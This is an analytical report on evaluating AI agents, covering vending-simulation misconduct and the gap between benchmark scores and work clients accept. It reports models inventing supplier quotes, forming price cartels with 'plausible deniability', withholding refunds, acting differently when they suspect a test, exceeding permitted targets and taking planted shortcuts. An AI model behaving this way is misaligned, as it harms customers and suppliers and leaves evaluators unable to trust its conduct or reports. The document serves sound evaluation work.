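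The cartels show the most skill. Without being told to, Opus 5 became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. But the arena makes this sort of scheme unusually profitable, because its customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Undercutting an agreed price of $2.15 by one cent costs less than 2 per cent of the margin on each drink and can win nearly every sale, whereas on a real street some people would buy from whichever machine was closer.

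GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence that an agent can do well without most of this misconduct. When Andon Labs put it in the arena with Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 made more money, refunded every customer who asked and quoted real prices to suppliers. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none. The only fault Andon Labs found in GPT-5.5's conduct was that it had joined price cartels, and it refused every invitation to join one in the later games against Fable 5.

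In the solo version, however, Opus 4.7 earned $3,413 (45 per cent) more than GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives margins of ±$1,181 and ±$1,346 on the two averages. If those are standard errors, the gap is 1.9 times its standard error. Neither result shows how much misconduct affects profit, because the two models differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conduct either. Opus 4.8 also lost money in ways unrelated to honesty: it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks.

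GPT-6 Astra's result further weakens the case that misconduct explains high profits. It has the highest solo average, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, and it lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

An evaluator could estimate how much a particular model gains from misconduct by running it with and without an instruction to deal honestly. A solo year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees, so 12 runs of each kind would cost about $2,500. Even then, balances vary too much between runs to reveal an effect the size of the unpaid refunds, roughly $100 a year, so effects that small have to be measured from the transaction records.

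### What the agent was told, and what it suspected

Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year, and has also told agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. An employee given that instruction might reasonably ask what the employer meant. One defence of the models is that they could tell it was a game and did what Andon Labs asked.

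GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and Opus 4.7 did not, though both had the same instructions, so the wording cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. It may still have made misconduct more likely in all of them. It also gives the evaluator no written rule to judge conduct by, leaving only the law and ordinary honesty. Adding a sentence that forbids false claims and price agreements would show which models break an explicit rule and which misbehave only when no rule is stated. TechRepublic cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

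Several models also showed signs of knowing that the business was simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors, found no rule against coordinating prices and went ahead. At other times it declined to collude because the simulation might punish it. This makes even its good conduct hard to interpret, because an agent that behaves well to avoid a programmed penalty may behave differently if it decides there is no penalty.

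An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower its earnings. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it, including how the simulator sets demand for each product. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its balance is a doubtful measure of how it would run a business it believed was real.

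Petersson argues, according to TechFeed, that misconduct in a simulation matters even though nobody gets hurt, because people can tell a video game from real life but nobody has established that models reliably can. Fable 5's reasoning supports his caution. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", so whatever it believed about the customers, it had not treated the simulation as a reason to suspend the rules. It later proposed price-fixing anyway, as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

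Testing with real customers would remove this excuse. In December 2026, Andon Labs introduced *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Its page shows small losses, such as $177 for a Christmas business with four sales. Evaluators can check the agents' conduct in this setting too, but mistakes and lies affect real people, so someone has to be ready to step in.

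### Counting harm to others

Deducting refunds corrects the agent's own accounts but does not show how the agent affected everyone else. Matched replacement is one way to measure that effect. The evaluator runs the market once with the agent and once with a reference policy in its place, keeping the rivals, customers and random draws as similar as possible. The difference in each party's outcome between the two runs is the agent's effect on that party.

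The table gives three invented agents that each earn $1,000 more than the reference policy would have.

| How the agent earned more | Agent | Rivals | Customers | Suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs and prices | +$1,000 | −$1,200 | +$900 | $0 | +$700 |
| Fixed prices with rivals | +$1,000 | +$800 | −$2,300 | $0 | −$500 |
| Invented supplier quotes | +$1,000 | $0 | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 |

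An evaluator who looked only at rivals would judge ordinary competition harmful and a cartel beneficial, because competition takes money from rivals while a cartel gives them some. The cartel harms customers, who pay higher prices and forgo some purchases. To measure that harm, the evaluator has to know what each item was worth to customers, which a simulator can record but a real shop usually cannot.

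The total is not enough either. Invented quotes only move money from one party to another, so the gains and losses add up to zero, and an evaluator who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. A useful report lists the agent's profit, the effect on each other party and any broken rules separately. Adding them into one score would raise the same weighting problem as in *StoreBench*.

The result also depends on the reference policy. Even a cartel member can look good for customers when compared with a script that charges very high prices. In an arena, rivals also react to the changed policy, so a rerun soon diverges from the original run. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence of how much Kimi lost when Opus 5 broke the truce, for example, and an evaluator would need many pairs starting from that day.

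### Reading the transcripts

In a Vending-Bench run, a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. That is too much for reviewers to read in full, so they need a clear definition of what they are looking for and an automatic way to find it.

Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs' reviewers count a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids penalizing honest mistakes, as does Kezendirane's recalculation of delivery scores.

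It also means two equally dishonest models can get different counts. A model with a limited working memory periodically replaces its older messages with a summary, which may leave out the true price. Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting did this more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. If Andon Labs was already using the same definition then, some of Opus 4.8's false statements may have been counted as forgetting instead of lying. The second half of the definition depends on seeing the model's reasoning, so evaluators will catch fewer lies by models whose developers release only a summary of that reasoning.

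Counts of misconduct are also hard to interpret without the number of opportunities for it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, but a model that made no truces could not have broken any. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. Andon Labs checked for this and found that the share of emails in which Fable 5 tried to coordinate was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

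Evaluators often use a model judge to search long transcripts, and its mistakes matter most when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 emails to suppliers contain a lie. A judge that catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest emails will flag 18 of the first kind and about 40 of the second. More than two-thirds of its accusations are then false. If people check a random sample to measure the two error rates, the evaluator can correct the total:

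true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In the example, the judge flags 2.88 per cent of emails, and the formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1 per cent. The formula corrects the total but does not identify which emails were lies. A better method for supplier quotes is to have a program compare each price the agent claims with the quotes it actually received, so the judge only has to extract the claim.

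An agent's written reasoning can make its conduct look better or worse than it was. Opus 5 turned down one price agreement because it might break American competition law, yet it proposed dividing the products among the competitors, which might break the same law. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time and never took part. A search for the word "collusion" would flag both models. Evaluators have to judge collusion by the agent's actions, and its reasoning is most useful for deciding whether a false statement was deliberate.

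### Planting a shortcut

In an open simulation, agents have different opportunities for misconduct, so their rates of misconduct are hard to compare. An evaluator can instead give every agent the same opportunity by planting a shortcut. The evaluator builds a task that can be done honestly, adds a forbidden way to get the same credit, and makes sure that any use of it leaves a trace.

Suppose an agent has to match 200 invoices to payments, and its folder contains a file of finished results that the instructions say not to use. The evaluator has put three distinctive errors in that file. An agent that does the work itself is very unlikely to make the same three errors, so a program can detect copying by looking for them, without a judge or access to the agent's reasoning. A second version of the task without the file shows whether the agent could have done the work honestly.

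The main result is the share of attempts that take the shortcut. It depends on whether the agent notices the shortcut as well as on whether it is willing to use it:

share taken = share noticed × share taken once noticed.

A weak model that finds the file in 10 per cent of attempts and uses it in half of those cheats in 5 per cent of attempts overall. A stronger model that finds it in 60 per cent and uses it in a fifth of those cheats in 12 per cent. The stronger model cheats more often overall, although it is less likely to use the file once it has found it. Telling both models about the file and the rule against using it would separate the ability to find the file from the tendency to use it.

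Andon Labs asserts that models are inclined to misbehave if their training environment rewards it, but its evidence comes from finished models with different training histories. A better test of whether reinforcement learning causes cheating compares two models built from the same original model, only one of which went through reinforcement learning. If that one takes more shortcuts, the training is a likely cause. However, the training may have made the model better at finding shortcuts without making it more likely to use the ones it finds, so evaluators need to measure both how often each model finds a shortcut and how often it then uses it.

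A planted shortcut can measure how willing an agent is to cheat, but not how much cheating inflates its score. Suppose an agent can honestly complete 70 per cent of its tasks and uses a shortcut on 30 per cent of them. If it cheats only on tasks it could have completed honestly, its score stays at 70. If it cheats at random, its score rises to 79, and if it cheats only on tasks it would have failed, its score rises to 100. The same rate of cheating can therefore inflate the score by anywhere from 0 to 30 points. To measure the inflation, the evaluator has to compare scores with and without the shortcut available.

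The evaluator also chooses how tempting and visible the shortcut is, so the rate applies to that shortcut and is weak evidence of how often an agent will meet one at work. An agent that recognises the file as bait may leave it alone and still exploit a flaw that nobody planted. Opus 4.8's worries about what the simulation might punish suggest this concern is realistic.

### Whether newer models cheat less

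OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results from a similar test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A result of zero does not rule out rare failures. If a model never cheats in 100 independent attempts, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 attempts. An agent that cheats in 0.3 per cent of tasks has a 78 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 500. OpenAI also designed the test in response to a known incident and trained the model that passed it, so the result may partly reflect training on similar situations.

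Vending-Bench results are consistent with OpenAI's account of Astra, but they don't show conduct improving steadily from one model to the next. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 went back to invented price quotes and cartels. Opus 5.5 avoided cartels but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to a supplier.

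Different tests can also give different results for the same model. Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and TechFeed contrasts this with the 11 broken truces that Andon Labs recorded. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic used its standard audits, whereas the arena combined a profit target, rivals and managers who never stepped in. An owner who plans to let an agent negotiate with suppliers should therefore look for a test with those conditions, and check the agent's claims against the quotes it received.

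## Comparing benchmark gains with work that clients accept

An agent can deal honestly with everyone and still submit work that its client rejects. Most benchmarks of professional work score something easier to measure than the client's decision, so an evaluator has to check how closely the score tracks that decision.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a spreadsheet that forecasts next quarter's cash. An automated test can open the file and check the closing balance, but it covers only what its author thought to check. With a rubric, a person or a model judges whether the spreadsheet meets each of a list of criteria, such as "includes the January tax payment". In a blind comparison, an accountant chooses the better of two spreadsheets, one by the agent and one by a professional, without knowing which is which. Evaluators can also ask whether the owner would accept the finished job. This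 comes closest to measuring what employers pay for, but it is slow and expensive, and reasonable clients disagree.

### How partial credit adds up

Rubrics usually give partial credit. If a report has ten criteria and the agent meets each one 90 per cent of the time, its average score is 90 per cent. If the criteria are independent, it meets all ten only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 50 criteria, the average score is still 90 per cent, but only about 0.5 per cent of reports meet all of them.

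Real failures are rarely independent. If a misread file makes a tenth of attempts fail every criterion and the rest are perfect, the average score is 90 per cent and 90 per cent of reports are complete. If every attempt misses one of the ten criteria, the average is still 90 per cent but no report is complete. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many reports are complete, and an evaluator has to count them directly.

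*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) does this for 130 tasks written by healthcare and finance professionals. The requests are as brief as a colleague's, and the agent has to work out what matters from the files, of which a typical task has 20 or more. A typical rubric has about 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The table shows how pass rates change under looser standards.

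| Standard | Claude Opus 5.5, healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5, finance | Median model, healthcare | Median model, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| At most one missed | 37.8% | 32.9% | – | – |
| At least 90% of criteria | 62.4% | 58.3% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at every standard. The same attempts look about two and a half times as successful when meeting 90 per cent of the criteria is enough to pass.

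The one criterion an agent misses can be the most important. In one task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's fund reports from going out that day. Somebody has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. An agent could find this error but advise sending the reports once someone confirms the currency, without waiting for the correction. It would fail one of 20 criteria and score 95 per cent, but the client could receive reports that overstate the holding by $25.7 million.

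Strict grading has the opposite fault, since it penalises a trivial omission as heavily as a serious one. A pass rate of 24.7 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing how often human professionals would meet every criterion on the same rubrics.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) applies the same rule to 70 questions about spreadsheets, with about 11 criteria each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3 per cent of attempts, and the median score was 19.3 per cent. Many answers are lists, such as the tenancies that will change rent in the next three years. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 left out three that appear on a separate tab, so a landlord couldn't rely on its list even if every entry was right. These scores don't estimate how well models handle ordinary spreadsheets, because each question started from a piece of work on which AI models had already failed.

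With the spreadsheet rubrics, partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Of the 791 criteria, 263 only forbid an error or apply only if the answer includes a certain item, so an empty answer meets them. An agent rewarded for each criterion it met would get about a third of the credit for an empty answer, while strict grading would give it zero.

A developer can't simply use strict grading as the reward, however. If a model passes 0.6 per cent of attempts, at least 95 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. It makes more sense to train on partial credit and still measure competence by the number of complete deliverables.

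### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of cases.

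Work that loses such a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29 per cent of its attempts bad or catastrophic and about half acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23 per cent, they preferred GPT-5's version.

Nor does winning make the work free, because somebody has to check it. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the reviewer redoes the whole job whenever the attempt is not good enough, the expected time in minutes is

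model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404,

where w is the share of attempts that are good enough. GPT-5 produced its files about 90 times as fast as a professional. But with w at 39 per cent, its rate of outright wins, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as doing the job by hand. GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, made the process slower. A model with a w of 80 per cent would roughly double the speed. Even a perfect one could not make it more than about 3.6 times as fast, unless reviewing also took less time.

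Because experts are expensive, the researchers also trained an automated grader. They scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two verdicts' scores. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent on average, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent. A grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50 per cent, so the automated grader's margin over that baseline is at most about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

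The grader, which is built on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors but would not remove such a preference. DAYJOB may have a milder form of the problem. Its judge is Claude Opus 4.8 and its top model is another Claude, but checking a figure in a file leaves less room for taste than choosing between two reports.

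GDPval's tasks are also more fully specified than most work. Its requests average 337 words, compared with 49 for DAYJOB's healthcare tasks. When the researchers cut GDPval's requests to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### A training gain measured by rubric

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), an October study from Tencent and Fudan University, reports that training produced a large gain on GDPval. The researchers built 16,665 tasks around real files in 40 fields, each with automatic checks and a rubric for a model judge. They had GLM 5.3 attempt the tasks, then trained two Qwen models to imitate its attempts. This is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the Qwen models were not trained to raise a reward.

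The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on GDPval and three other benchmarks of agent work.

| Benchmark | Average score, before | Average score, after | Tasks passed, before | Tasks passed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 45.5 | 73.6 | – | – |
| APEX-Agents | 5.0 | 21.3 | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 11.4 | 28.7 | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| WildClawBench | 18.6 | 29.9 | 7.6% | 20.0% |

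The GDPval figure is a rubric score on 201 tasks, and no experts compared the outputs. So it does not mean that the trained model matches professionals on 74 per cent of tasks, and it is not comparable with Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6 per cent. The other benchmarks give better evidence of usable work because the share of tasks passed rose along with the average score, which partial credit alone can't explain. The trained model still failed at least four tasks in five on these benchmarks.

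Much of the Base model's 28-point gain may come from learning to work as an agent at all. "Base" means that it had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions and use tools. The second model, Qwen3.5-27B, had already had that training, and its GDPval score rose only from 79.4 to 82.4. Even this smaller gain may overstate the second model's improvement. After training, it met about 6.4 percentage points more of the individual criteria, but its official score, which weights them, rose by only 3.0 points, so the newly met criteria probably mattered less than average.

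Some of the improvement could come from the models' familiarity with the software. GDPval ran in Claude Code, one of the two agent programs used to produce the training examples, and a separate experiment found that models tended to do better in the program they had trained with. But scores also rose on APEX-Agents, which ran in a third program, so familiarity does not explain all of the improvement.

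An evaluator should also check where the agent found its information. After training, Qwen3.5-27B visited 6.5 outside websites per task, more than five times as many as before. The researchers interpret this as more thorough exploration, and they may be right, but GDPval's public tasks come with their rubrics, so an evaluator should check that the agent didn't find the rubrics online. DAYJOB prevents this by blocking web access. To test whether clients would prefer the new work, experts could blindly compare 100 pairs of outputs from before and after training, which would take them a little over 100 hours.

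### Code that passes its tests

In open-source software, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept each proposed change, or patch, and merge it into the program. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a small trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. 38 per cent of its attempts passed the original programmers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and found that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. Those four needed about 26 minutes of repair each, mostly to add tests and documentation, while the average task had taken a person 1.3 hours. The agent had done useful work, but the test score did not measure how much repair its patches still needed.

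A later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

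METR allows for this strictness by dividing every acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model whose patches are accepted 34 per cent of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After the adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that did not fix the problem or broke something else. The gap is less certain than its standard error implies, because that error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent. That figure is based on only 47 human patches, so the true rate could be from about 55 to 81 per cent, and the example model's adjusted rate could be from 42 to 62 per cent.

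METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of mergeable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after review, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Acceptance rose from older models to newer ones. The study is good evidence of a gap between test scores and acceptance, but weak evidence that the gap was growing. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among the leading models alone, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

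FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to score patches as a project's maintainers would judge them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover correctness, tests, style and whether the patch stays within the scope of the request. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that the score is a weighted sum of the criteria, but a patch that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. Because the score is an average, 45 per cent does not mean that maintainers would merge 45 per cent of the patches.

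Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent. The trained model, SWE-2, also gained 4.5 to 5.8 points on three other coding benchmarks. Seven weeks later, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
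|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

SWE-2 fell from third of these six models on the older benchmark to last on the newer one. Its training may have suited the older benchmark better, but two other models lost nearly as large a share of their scores, so the drop does not prove this. Kimi K3's score on version 2.0 would help to settle the question. A score of about 18 per cent would mean that the gain from training had carried over, while about 24 per cent would mean that it had vanished. SWE-2 comes within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 but scores only 27.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4, against 55.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. Some of this unevenness was there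 before Cognition's training, as Kimi K3 had scored 21.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Many tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model that failed all the faulty problems could not score above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for honest improvement.

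This seems to conflict with METR's finding that only one of 27 problems had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted. But OpenAI's sample was made up of problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are bound to be more common.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The problems come from public projects, which AI developers also use as training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled fixes in detail. A score can therefore rise because a model has memorized more answers, which doesn't help a client with a new problem.

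OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, so if the estimate is right, at least ten percentage points came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out.

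### Finished freelance projects

Flawed grading does not explain every large gain. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

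Gaming the grader probably doesn't explain most of this rise. Each agent's work is compared with a professional's whole project, so an agent can't collect points for headings or for avoiding errors. To gain 39 points by deception alone, it would have to pass off inferior work as equal to a professional's in more than a third of projects. Claude Opus 5.5's 21 per cent is also close to its pass rates on DAYJOB, which has different tasks and a different way of grading. That could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if both benchmarks measure a real ability to finish jobs.

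The arithmetic of partial credit helps explain why the rise was so fast. If a project has 50 independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 93 per cent of the time completes about 2.5 per cent of projects. At 98 per cent reliability, it completes more than a third. A modest gain in reliability can thus produce a surge in finished work. Clients pay for finished projects, so the surge is real for them, but it does not mean that the agent has become 16 times as skilled. The index also compares finished models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning produced the gain.

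Freelance projects are jobs that a client can describe, hand over and get back finished. The index therefore leaves out work that goes on for months with no final deliverable, such as running a shop or managing staff, as well as the skill of deciding which projects are worth doing. A grade for the result also doesn't show whether the agent broke any rules while working, or whether the client would have found a fault after paying.

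Even at a success rate of 41.3 per cent, most projects fall short of the professional's standard, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail must check them all. Given GDPval's times for reviewing and redoing work, an agent that succeeds this often would save about 13 per cent of a professional's time.
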